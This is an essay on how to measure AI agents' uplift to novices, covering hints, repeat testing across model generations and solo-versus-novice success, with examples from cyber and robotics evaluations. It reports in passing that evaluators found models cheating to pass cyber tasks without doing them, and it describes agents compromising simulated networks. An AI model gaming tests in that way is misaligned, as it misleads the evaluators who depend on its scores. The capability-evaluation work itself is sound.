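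The reanalysis calculates how many attempts an agent could make while its overall chance of success stayed at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the ten failures at each milestone support this limit for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only ten. A person who saves working code after each step is closer to the second case, so a record of complete failure is much less reassuring about someone who can keep trying. Both figures also assume that an agent starting from a prepared stage does at least as well as one that reached it by itself.

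### What subtasks did in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 40 professional-level security challenges. Each model attempted each challenge once with a list of subtasks and once without. The subtasks were questions about intermediate steps, and the answer to the last one was the flag.

| Model | Solved without subtasks (of 40) | Solved with subtasks (of 40) |
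|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 |

Across all eight models, the total rose from 31 to 35 out of 320, and most of the individual changes are small enough to be due to chance. Some of the gain may also come from extra steps rather than the information in the subtasks. Agents had 15 steps for a whole challenge without subtasks but five for each subtask, so a challenge with five subtasks allowed 25.

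Subtasks can also reveal answers. In one example from the paper, answering one question requires identifying the file that contains a weakness, and the next question includes the file's name. GPT-4o got the first of these wrong but answered all the later ones correctly and found the flag. Counting this run as a success would be reasonable only if the person using the agent could have identified the file.

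The subtasks did help with some harder challenges. With a different software setup and the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 8 challenges without subtasks and 11 with them. The hardest one it solved without subtasks had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, and the hardest one it solved with them had taken just over two hours. A subtask for the most difficult challenge in the set pointed to the right technique, but no model could use it to solve the challenge.

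These scores are now out of date. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Comparing results across years requires checking both the hints and the number of attempts. For instance, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives one model a score of 25% without subtasks, but it counts a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds.

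Researchers can measure partial progress without giving the agent subtasks. In DeepRed, a set of security challenges, van Deursen and Izadi award partial credit by checking records of each run against checkpoints taken from published solutions. This is a good alternative for benchmarks with built-in stages, such as Drone-Bench with its five subtasks, if researchers want to know what an agent can do when given only the goal.

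### Tips that lower scores

More recent studies have also found that advice can be useless or harmful. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026) covers ten models and 200 security challenges. Models succeeded 9.5 percentage points more often on a system with more than 100 security tools preinstalled than on an ordinary one. On well-equipped systems, category-specific tips and automatically generated prompts often lowered scores. An evaluator who recorded only the prompt would have missed the most helpful change, which was in the software.

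A worked example may help more than a general reminder. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested six models from the same 116 starting points in simulated household tasks. A one-line reminder to consider how the requirements depended on each other changed success rates by between −2.8% and +5.2%. Adding an example of the right order raised one model's success rate from 41.7% to 58.3% but lowered another's from 89.7% to 85.3%. That drop is about five of the 116 cases, so it could be due to chance.

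Giving a model the answer doesn't always improve its score. *InnovatorBench* (2025) gave an agent the reference solution to various AI research tasks. Scores rose on exploratory tasks, where the agent no longer had to devise a method, and fell on tasks that involved constructing, filtering or augmenting data. The paper attributes the fall to the agent's weak coding, which caused it to fail when it tried to copy the solution exactly.

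Andy's *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* describes a small test of whether models could plan how to machine metal parts. Andy asked models to review their own plans with no guidance, a single sentence of guidance, or 20 lines about common mistakes. None of these reviews improved the scores.

The most likely explanation for these mixed results is that a hint helps when it gives the agent something it lacks and can use. Sol needed facts about suppliers and stands and could act on them. A general tip may add nothing to what a strong model would do anyway, and may lead it to abandon a better plan. So evaluators can't assume that a model will perform best with a detailed expert prompt.

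### Narrow and broad instructions

Telling an agent where to look is one of the most common hints in security tests. Wiz Research and Irregular gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten challenges based on real incidents. The models solved nine when told which website contained the flaw. They solved fewer when given only the wider domain that hosted all the challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. With this wider scope, they tended to jump between sites without investigating promising leads in depth.

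The narrow version is fair if the user already has one website in mind, because a novice can supply its address. But the instructions also implied that the site had a flaw worth finding, which someone testing a real site wouldn't know.

A narrow starting point can also mislead an agent. In a real investigation, researchers gave an agent three locations that an initial scan had found. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, concentrating on those locations, and didn't find the problem. A human investigator started again with a wider search and found it in about five minutes. The person had watched the agent fail first, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it shows how partial results can restrict an agent's search.

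Some newer tests leave out this help. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, models work on real systems without planted flaws, and the researchers don't tell them where to look or how to proceed. Such tests give much better evidence of what an agent could do for someone with no specialist knowledge, although models may still fail every time if the target is very hard.

### When the need for hints falls

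Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built Incalmo, a toolkit that converts a model's plans for attacking a network into specific commands. They tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, none of which had active defences. With the toolkit, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more. Without it, no model completed an attack, and only one retrieved any files.

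Most of the specialist knowledge was in the toolkit. The prompts only introduced the toolkit, the scenario and the goal, so judging by the prompts alone would understate how much help the models had. The toolkit's makers had also built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, which puts the toolkit's help close to level 4 on the scale.

Anthropic later compared an older and a newer model on one of these networks, a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Claude Sonnet 3.5 succeeded with the toolkit, but with only standard security tools it stopped before finding the target computers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the simulation with standard tools in two of five runs. Schneier noted in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (January 2026) that the standard tools were open source, so a novice could get them without a specialist's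 help.

Two successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The two models also may not have met the same standard. In the published example, the older model retrieved 48 database files with the toolkit, while the newer model retrieved at least two without it. The need for expert-built software had fallen on some networks, but on five of the nine in the later comparison, the newer model still couldn't make meaningful progress without the toolkit.

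Tracking how much help models need can reveal progress while their success rates are still zero when given only the goal. In this invented example, each number is the count of successes in 22 runs, and passing requires at least 21.

| Hint level | Older model | Middle model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Bare goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Name of the field or tool | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Ordered subtasks | 0 | 5 | 21 |
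| 3. Fix for the obstacle | 4 | 21 | 22 |
| 4. Part of the solution | 21 | 22 | 22 |

The lowest passing level fell from 4 to 3 to 2, so each model needed less help than the one before. Testing only the bare goal would not have shown this improvement, because all three models scored zero on it.

This happens because a long task gives an agent more chances to fail. Suppose a task requires five correct decisions, and an agent makes each one correctly with probability p. Its success rate when given only the goal is p⁵. If p rises from 0.3 in an older agent to 0.5 in a newer one, that rate rises from 0.2% to 3%, and the newer agent would still have about an even chance of failing all of 20 runs. If a hint supplies three of the decisions, the success rate is p², which rises from 9% to 25%. In 20 runs, the older agent would then succeed about twice on average, and the newer one five times.

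The comparison works only if the hints stay the same from one model to the next. It's also safer to use private tasks, since a newer model may need fewer hints only because its training data included published solutions. The levels aren't evenly spaced, so two models that each improved by one level may have improved by very different amounts. A fall from level 4 to level 2 is evidence of progress, but it can't be used to predict when a model will succeed when given only the goal.

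## Repeating the same task with each generation of models

A trial shows how accessible a task is with the models available at the time. Repeating it with each model generation, meaning models released at about the same time, shows whether the task is becoming more accessible and how quickly. A higher score is evidence of a better model only if the rest of the test has stayed the same. Researchers can control most of the test, but they can't stop the agent software, people's knowledge and the answers available online from changing.

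### What to keep fixed

| Keep fixed | A change that would look like progress |
|---|---|
| Task and pass standard | Dropping a step that earlier models failed |
| Environment | A robot maker's update that makes the robot easier to connect to |
| Prompt and hint level | Naming the right software library |
| Scoring, including any reference solution | A more lenient grader |
| Budget | Ten hours per run instead of one |
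| Number of runs | Reporting the best of ten runs instead of the best of three |

The number of runs can have a large effect on the results. A model that succeeds in 20% of runs has a 49% chance of at least one success in three runs and an 89% chance in ten. If one success counted as solving the task and researchers raised the number of runs between generations, a new model that was no better than the last would seem much more capable.

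The environment includes how a model controls the equipment. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found that a model's score depended as much on the robot and the control method as on the model itself. When models chose each movement of a robot arm, even the best completed only 5.5% of its kitchen tasks. Models did far better when they supervised a controller that other researchers had already trained.

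Researchers also need to decide whether to let a model remember its earlier attempts. In Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler's *DrivingBench*, models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a course marked with cones, and each gets up to three attempts in one continuous chat. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt and finished the course on its second. Claude Fable 5.1 managed 9%, 10% and then 45%. These attempts are best reported separately, because the model can learn from its mistakes and so they aren't independent. Berman and colleagues found that on two simple control tasks most models did about equally well on their first try, while newer ones improved much more on later tries, so a test that allowed only one try would have missed most of that progress.

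The budget is harder to set, because the same limit can affect old and new models differently. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the compute limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve. The study covered seven benchmarks, and The Decoder reports that newer models gained disproportionately from larger budgets. Suppose an old model passes 20% of runs on a $5 budget and 25% on a $500 budget, while a new model passes 30% and 60%. The improvement is 10 percentage points on the small budget and 35 on the large one.

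METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is enough when extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure must account for spending. A practical solution is to test every generation at the same two or three budgets. Researchers should record spending in both tokens and money, since token prices differ between models. At least one budget should be large, because AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that small budgets don't reveal what recent models can do in security.

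### What researchers can't keep fixed

Agent software changes constantly, and a new model may not work well with an old version. The best solution is to test the old and new models with both versions of the software.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 45% | 75% |

In this invented example, upgrading only the model adds 25 points, and upgrading the software as well brings the gain to 55. The 25-point gain is better for studying models, and the 55-point gain is better for judging what people can now do.

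Comparing generations requires access to the older model, which its developer may have withdrawn. Researchers should test both models on the same task while both are available. They can also include an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, as a lasting baseline. On security tasks, UK AISI found that recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

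A model can also change without getting a new name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's 32-step simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the later version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

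In trials with people, each round needs new recruits who take the same screening test, because someone who has done the task before may no longer be a novice. The unaided baseline can also rise as better guides appear online. Suppose unaided novices' success rate rises from 10% to 20% between rounds, while the rate for novices with a model rises from 55% to 70%. Uplift has risen from 45 to 50 percentage points, but a team that reused its control group from the first round would wrongly report 60.

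Unaided performance could also fall as people come to rely on agents. The participants in Project Fetch all used Claude every day, and Anthropic reports that some of those who had to work without it felt their coding skills had become less sharp.

Keeping tasks private prevents published solutions, for a while, from inflating newer models' scores. Researchers can also vary the tasks' details. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practises each task five times with a simulated robot and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. Berman and colleagues went further and invented a pinball-like task, because the standard control problems appear so often in training data.

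Newer models may also be better at finding ways to pass without doing the task. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Researchers should read the records of successful runs, and if they close a loophole, they should retest the older models as well.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic repeated its robot-dog experiment within a year. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams of four. None had much experience with robots, though a couple had entered Lego robotics competitions at school. One team could use Claude and the other had only the internet. Each team had a day to make an off-the-shelf robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a control program they had written, and finally without a person steering.

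The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. Neither got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The unaided team believed an incorrect claim they found online, gave up on the easiest way to connect and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint. Without it they might have completed fewer tasks, so their results overstate what they could do unaided.

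On the four tasks that both teams completed and Anthropic later repeated, the unaided team took 361 minutes and the team with Claude took 181. The unaided team was faster at writing a control program and at tracking the robot's position, but its controller showed only occasional still images, while the Claude team's controller showed live video. On position tracking, the Claude team had a solution that was nearly correct except that the coordinates were flipped, and it spent time on a completely different approach before going back to fix it.

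Before the experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, and it couldn't even connect to the robot. In 2026 the company repeated the tasks that didn't involve a handheld controller, using Claude Opus 4.7 in its coding agent, Claude Code. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved commands and let the model move on to each new task. Anthropic ran three trials and reports the average times.

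| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks both teams completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Those four plus one more | Not completed | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetches the ball by itself | No | No | No |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was about 38 times faster than the unaided team and 19 times faster than the team with Claude. It still couldn't complete the final task, fetching the ball. It moved the robot into position behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original participants programmed the robot to fetch the ball, which suggests the task still needs some specialist skill, though this is only one person's result.

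The two solo tests give the fairest comparison between generations. Opus 4.1 got stuck connecting to the robot, and less than a year later Opus 4.7 completed five tasks. Comparing Opus 4.7 with the teams is less fair because both the model and the involvement of people differ. No team worked with Opus 4.7, so the repeat shows what the model can do but doesn't measure uplift for novices. Opus 4.7 may also have benefited from better agent software and from newer guides to the robot in its training data.

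The first phase was also very small. Anthropic randomised eight people into two teams, so each condition had only one result. Even if Claude made no difference, its team would have had a 50% chance of being faster. The size of the gap is more persuasive, but without more teams we can't know how much their times normally vary. The participants were skilled programmers who used Claude daily, so they were novices only at robotics. Anthropic expects that people less familiar with AI would show a smaller difference.

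Three successful trials also can't establish that Opus 4.7 is reliable. They are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37% (a one-sided 95% bound), because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Ten successes in ten trials would raise that bound to 74%. Three failures at fetching the ball would be compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. Opus 4.7's times varied little between trials, which is encouraging, but a model can be consistently fast when it succeeds and still sometimes fail.

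### Drone-Bench

Each trial of Project Fetch needed a real robot, so the experiment is slow to repeat. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* moved most of the testing into a simulation. Andon Labs, a start-up that evaluates AI models, created a benchmark called Drone-Bench, in which coding agents write software that makes a drone find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs ran the tests and didn't give Anthropic access to the benchmark, so Anthropic couldn't train its models on it.

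| Subtask | What the agent's software must do |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles |
| Localize | Work out the drone's position from its camera |
| Navigate | Plan and fly a route between rooms |
| Detect | Find the target person in the video |
| Follow | Keep that person in view at a steady distance |

Andon Labs' staff worked with coding agents to write a reference solution for each subtask, and showed that together these solutions could complete the whole job on a real drone. A model passes a subtask if it does at least as well as the reference. Because the staff were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, and worked with agents, the benchmark can't show how a model compares with an unaided roboticist. The reference also has to stay the same from year to year, because rebuilding it with better agents would raise the standard, and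 a new model might then score lower than its predecessor.

Andon Labs tested 15 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models generally got further on every subtask. Fable 5 did best, passing four of the five subtasks, but no model exceeded about 47% of the reference level on reconstruction. Anthropic and Andon Labs found that, on a real drone, Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than the reference did. But errors in its map carried over into localization and navigation, and at one point it flew the drone at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

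A test of the whole job would have recorded only that Fable 5 failed. The subtask results showed that it was one part away from succeeding, so a later model's success would be less surprising. Soon afterwards, in September, Bloj (2026) reported in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass the benchmark, outperforming the reference on all five subtasks.

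Results on a related task suggest that reconstruction is improving more widely. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, agents draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photos of each. Gemini 4 Carbon matches the human score of 0.586, on a scale where random answers score 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 score higher than Fable 5.

Separate scores are useful even when the overall score doesn't change from one model to the next. Berman and colleagues found that Claude models from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 had similar average scores on a set of navigation tasks. But Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at correcting an incomplete turn, and its score for getting around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%.

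Dividing the job into subtasks also gives the agents a hint. One critic found the structure too rigid, arguing that a person looking for someone in an office would start walking and avoid obstacles along the way rather than map the whole floor first. The benchmark's makers replied that the alternative is to let the model choose each small movement, which models do very badly and which makes the drone too slow to follow anyone. Berman and colleagues found a similar problem with legged robots, which need about 83 decisions a second for direct control, while current models take several seconds for each one.

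The reply is a good reason to have agents write software instead of steering the drone themselves, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because an agent could write software that follows a different plan. The list of ordered subtasks is a level 2 hint on the scale used earlier. All the models got the same hint, so comparing them is fair, but passing Drone-Bench doesn't show that an agent could do the job for someone who supplied only the goal. Running each new model a few times with only the goal would test that.

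The test conditions were also easier than many real ones. The drone flew slowly around one office with a limited number of people.

### Best runs and average runs

Andon Labs ran ten simulations of each of the five subtasks. Fable 5's best runs passed four subtasks, but its average performance passed three. Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that average performance is about six months behind best performance. If GPT-6 Astra passed on its best runs and this lag holds, models would pass all five on average by about March 2027. The estimate comes from one benchmark over a short period, so the real lag could easily be different.

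Reporting only the best run can make an unreliable model look dependable. An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Failed runs do little harm in a simulator, but they could be expensive for someone flying a real drone in an office.

Models can score very high on average on easy questions and still be quite inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four similar questions. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and closely related questions. The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the results probably exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

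Small failure rates also compound over a long task. An agent that completes each of five steps 90% of the time finishes the whole task only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To finish the task 90% of the time, it would need to complete each step about 98% of the time.

That calculation assumes that the steps are independent and the agent gets one try at each. If it can recognise a failure and try again once, its success rate rises from 90% to 99% on each step and from 59% to 95% on the whole job. A new model may therefore be much better at a long task mainly because it checks its work. Anthropic and Andon Labs describe a run in which Fable 5 built its own rough version of the test environment, which helped it fix some easy bugs before submitting its code.

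The steps in a task often aren't independent. Fable 5's poor map made two later steps harder, so multiplying the success rates of the separate steps would have overestimated the success rate for the whole flight. Researchers should test the complete job as well as its parts, and report both the average and the best result.

### Time horizons in security

Comparing models on one task becomes less informative once they nearly always pass it. Evaluators can instead take a large set of tasks and estimate how long an expert would need for each. They then find the task length at which a model succeeds at a chosen rate, which is called the model's time horizon. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

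A common way to estimate a time horizon is to fit this curve to the model's results:

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the expert's time, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is h × 0.25^(1/b), which is 30 minutes if h is two hours and b is 1. Reported time horizons for the same model can therefore be very different, depending on the success rate used.

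In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons on its security tasks were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were exceptions or part of a new, faster trend.

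Other researchers have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculates that METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. These studies use similar methods and some of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

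AISI's estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend much on any one model. Leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A bigger weakness is that only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

Time horizons are also a poor measure of specialist skill, because a task can take a long time without being difficult. These invented examples show the difference:

| Task | Expert's time | Unaided novices who pass |
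|---|---|---|
| Check 300 settings files against a list | 4 hours | 90% |
| Find an unfamiliar flaw in a program | 4 hours | 0% |
| Recognise that a strange reading comes from a faulty sensor | 2 minutes | 5% |

A model that can check the settings files barely changes what novices can do, even though it saves someone half a day. Many more novices could complete the task with a model that recognises the faulty sensor, a step that takes an expert only two minutes. Time horizons are still useful for measuring how long agents can work alone, but a study of access should also measure how often unaided novices pass the same tasks.

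### When to replace a task

A test is saturated when models pass so often that it can no longer distinguish between them. AISI's security tasks have nearly reached this point. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons. Keeping the limit allows comparisons with older models but understates what the newer ones can do. METR notes that many benchmarks based on human performance stop being useful as models get very good.

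Saturation is also a result in a study of access. If unaided novices nearly always fail a task and an agent given only the goal nearly always completes it, the model no longer needs a specialist's help. Researchers should record the date, model and cost. They can then make the same task harder by lowering the cost limit or requiring greater reliability. In Project Fetch, they could keep the same robot and concentrate on fetching the ball.

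A reasonable rule is to replace a task when two generations in a row have passed it with at least 90% reliability, given the bare goal and the usual budget. Showing 90% reliability at 95% confidence takes 29 successes in 29 runs. Researchers don't need to run every task that many times. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

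Researchers should run both the old and new tasks on at least two generations of models. Suppose one generation passes the old task 40% of the time and the new task 5% of the time, and the next generation passes them 97% and 45% of the time. With all four results, researchers can see that the models improved on both tasks. If they had tested the first generation only on the old task and the second only on the new one, they would have seen a rise from 40% to 45% and concluded that little had changed.

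A task that every model fails may still be worth keeping. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robotics benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Progress on tasks that need precision was not measurable between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the following three months, the leading system's odds on those tasks, which Playground uses to compare systems, rose 21-fold. Researchers who had dropped the precision tasks in August for lack of progress would have missed the improvement.

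## From a model's solo success to a novice's success

Solo runs cost far less than trials with people, so they provide most of the evidence about newer models. If an agent can do a task by itself, sometimes anyone who can start the agent can do the task too. But in a typical solo run, a researcher has set up the computer, written the prompt and checked the answer, and a novice would have to do all of that without the researcher.

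### The steps left for the novice

| Step | What the researcher does in a solo run | How to test it with novices |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what to ask for | Writes a clear goal | Describe the situation in lay words and see what prompts they write |
| Installing and starting the agent | Uses a computer that is ready to go | Give them a new laptop and a budget, and time them until the agent runs its first command |
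| Supplying access and materials | Provides the files, passwords and equipment | Give them only what they would really have, and record what else the agent needs |
| Noticing a wrong result | Scores the output against an answer key | Show them correct and faulty results and ask which they would accept |
| Recovering from a stall | Restarts programs that hang | Start them in a saved session where the agent has stopped making progress |
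| Physical work | Connects the equipment, or uses a simulator | Have them do it by following the agent's instructions |

Small losses compound across these steps, as they do across the steps an agent takes on its own. Suppose 90% of novices write a usable prompt, 80% of those get the agent running, 90% of those supply what it needs, and the agent then succeeds 95% of the time. Only 62% of novices finish the task (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95), even though the agent's solo score is 95%. Multiplying gives the exact rate here because each figure counts only the people who got through the earlier steps. If researchers tested each step on new recruits instead, the product would probably be too low, since people who can't install the agent would often have written a poor prompt too.

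Real users also tend to work differently from a researcher with a finished prompt. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzes 11,579 coding sessions in which developers rarely specified the task at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. This could help novices, who don't have to get everything right in the first message. But refining a request requires noticing what is wrong with the last answer, which a novice may not be able to do.

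Supplying what the agent needs can be hard because some of it isn't in any file. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) summarises a study that observed 19 developers using an agent. The main barrier was the agent's lack of tacit knowledge, the things experienced people know but haven't written down. The developers could supply some of this knowledge when the agent went wrong, but a novice often doesn't have it.

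A test of whether novices notice faulty results needs separate scores for correct and faulty results, because a novice who accepts everything would score perfectly on the correct ones while missing every faulty one. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and the novice accepts all its work, one in five accepted results is faulty. If the novice catches half of the faulty results and still accepts all the correct ones, one in nine accepted results is faulty. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the results are for.

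### RAND's retest of its own challenges

After its trial with people, RAND gave the same security challenges, including the two that nearly everyone had failed, to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported that the agent had solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants were given eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to work around hung processes. RAND concluded that people with no security expertise can now solve all of these challenges if they can install Claude Code.

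No novices took part in the retest, so this conclusion is an inference. The prompts were plain, but researchers who knew the challenges wrote them. Working around a hung process is easy only for someone who can tell a stuck program from a slow one. At least one run also seems to have had a head start. RAND saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on a target system, which saved time and money. That matters to anyone defending a partly repaired system, but a novice starting on an untouched one wouldn't have the same advantage.

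The retest also changed two things at once, by using newer models and by running them in an agent, whereas the participants had used chatbots. A person using a chatbot has to copy each command, run it and paste back the error message, and can make a mistake at each step. Researchers could separate the two changes by running the 2025 models in an agent and giving people the 2026 models as chatbots. If the 2025 models solved the challenges in an agent, they were already capable enough during the trial, and the chatbot format held people back. A trial using chatbots would then have badly understated the risk even at the time.

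Still, RAND's conclusion is probably right for these particular challenges. A flag confirms success, so novices don't have to judge the result for themselves. The rest of their job is mostly ordinary computer work, and RAND points out that chatbots can help with the installation. Novices can also try repeatedly. If only 30% of their one-hour runs succeeded, and the runs were independent, eight hours would be enough for a 94% chance of at least one success. Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with this. Anthropic found in an analysis of misuse that working across every stage of an attack is no longer limited to the most technically sophisticated people.

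A small trial could settle whether novices can do the task. If 14 novices each had a new laptop, a modest budget and eight hours, and all of them passed, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that more than 80% of similar novices would pass. They wouldn't need a large control group, because the earlier trial showed how rarely people pass the harder challenges without an agent.

The closest thing to such a trial so far is a case study of one person. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a newcomer to security challenges who used an agent framework called CAI. It suggests that the agent gave the newcomer structure and an overview, which let them think about strategy early on. But the newcomer was a skilled IT professional, who would have had little trouble with steps that might stop an office worker.

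RAND goes further and considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. The retest is weaker evidence for this claim because its targets had no active defenders and, unlike real systems, had flags to confirm that an attack had worked. RAND recommends that future tests include people defending the system.

Another team was more cautious about a similar retest. In the original study, reported in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), participants used GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, or one of two other tools. In July 2026, the researchers ran the same tasks with Claude Code alone, which was faster than the participants with Copilot but slower than those with the other tools. As for people, the researchers only speculated that participants using a coding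 agent would have come closer to the results of the two faster groups.

### Why a model can beat the people using it

In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, people with a model often did worse than the model alone, so a model's solo success can't be assumed to be the minimum a novice would achieve with it.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 0.253 | 0.492 (best model) |
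| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 (best model) |
| Human pathogens | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best), 0.107 (average) |

Part of the gap in the first two rows arises because researchers identify the best model after scoring all of them, while a novice has to choose one beforehand. The novices also seem to have trusted the models too little. About 83% of those with access to models tried to verify the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

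A simple formula shows how a person can either raise or lower a model's score. Let M be the model's success rate alone. When the model is right, the person rejects or spoils its answer with probability w. When it is wrong, the person notices with probability c and then reaches a correct answer with probability f. Someone who has the model running therefore succeeds with probability:

N₁ = M(1 − w) + (1 − M)cf

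Suppose a novice spoils 10% of a model's correct answers (w), notices half of the wrong ones (c) and fixes half of those (f). If the model alone succeeds 40% of the time (M), the novice using it succeeds 51% of the time (36% + 15%), a clear improvement. If the model alone succeeds 90% of the time, the novice using it succeeds 83.5% of the time (81% + 2.5%), so the same habits do harm. They start to do harm when M rises above cf ÷ (cf + w), which is about 71% here. As models improve, more tasks will pass that point, and novices will have to interfere less to get the best results.

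The solo score can also be too low because the model worked under worse conditions than the novices. On the multiple-choice tests, Zhang and colleagues had the models answer directly, with no worked examples, while the novices had hours, the internet and several models to consult. On the long virology task, the models had to find the literature themselves, while the novices were given the paper. Working alone with the same materials and tools as the novices, the models might have scored much higher.

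On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices with models beat the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended questions. But the novices' score of 0.278 on 18 questions is what five correct answers would give, and the 95% interval for five out of 18, about 10% to 53%, easily includes the best model's score. Because the sample is so small and some of the questions were also posted online, this is poor evidence that people added anything.

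A live security contest gives a clearer comparison, because everyone faced the same 17 newly written challenges. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 contestants who had access to an AI assistant, and ran agents alone in parallel. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost about $96. Poor prompts and missing context held contestants back more than the model's reasoning did. Less experienced contestants often repeated a request, hoping for a better answer, but some who knew little about security used the assistant to learn the concepts and then solved challenges they couldn't have solved otherwise.

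That agent was the best of 12 combinations of model and software, so an average novice picking an agent would have done worse. But the contest suggests that a low score for assisted novices can be a misleading forecast. Contestants handed over larger parts of the work as the day went on. If novices learn to hand over the whole task to an agent that can run its own commands, their results could move towards the solo score even if the model doesn't improve.

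### Physical work

An agent can't hold a pipette or check whether a wire is loose. For tasks that involve physical work, a solo run usually covers only the planning and the software, and a high score on those parts may be weak evidence of success at the whole job.

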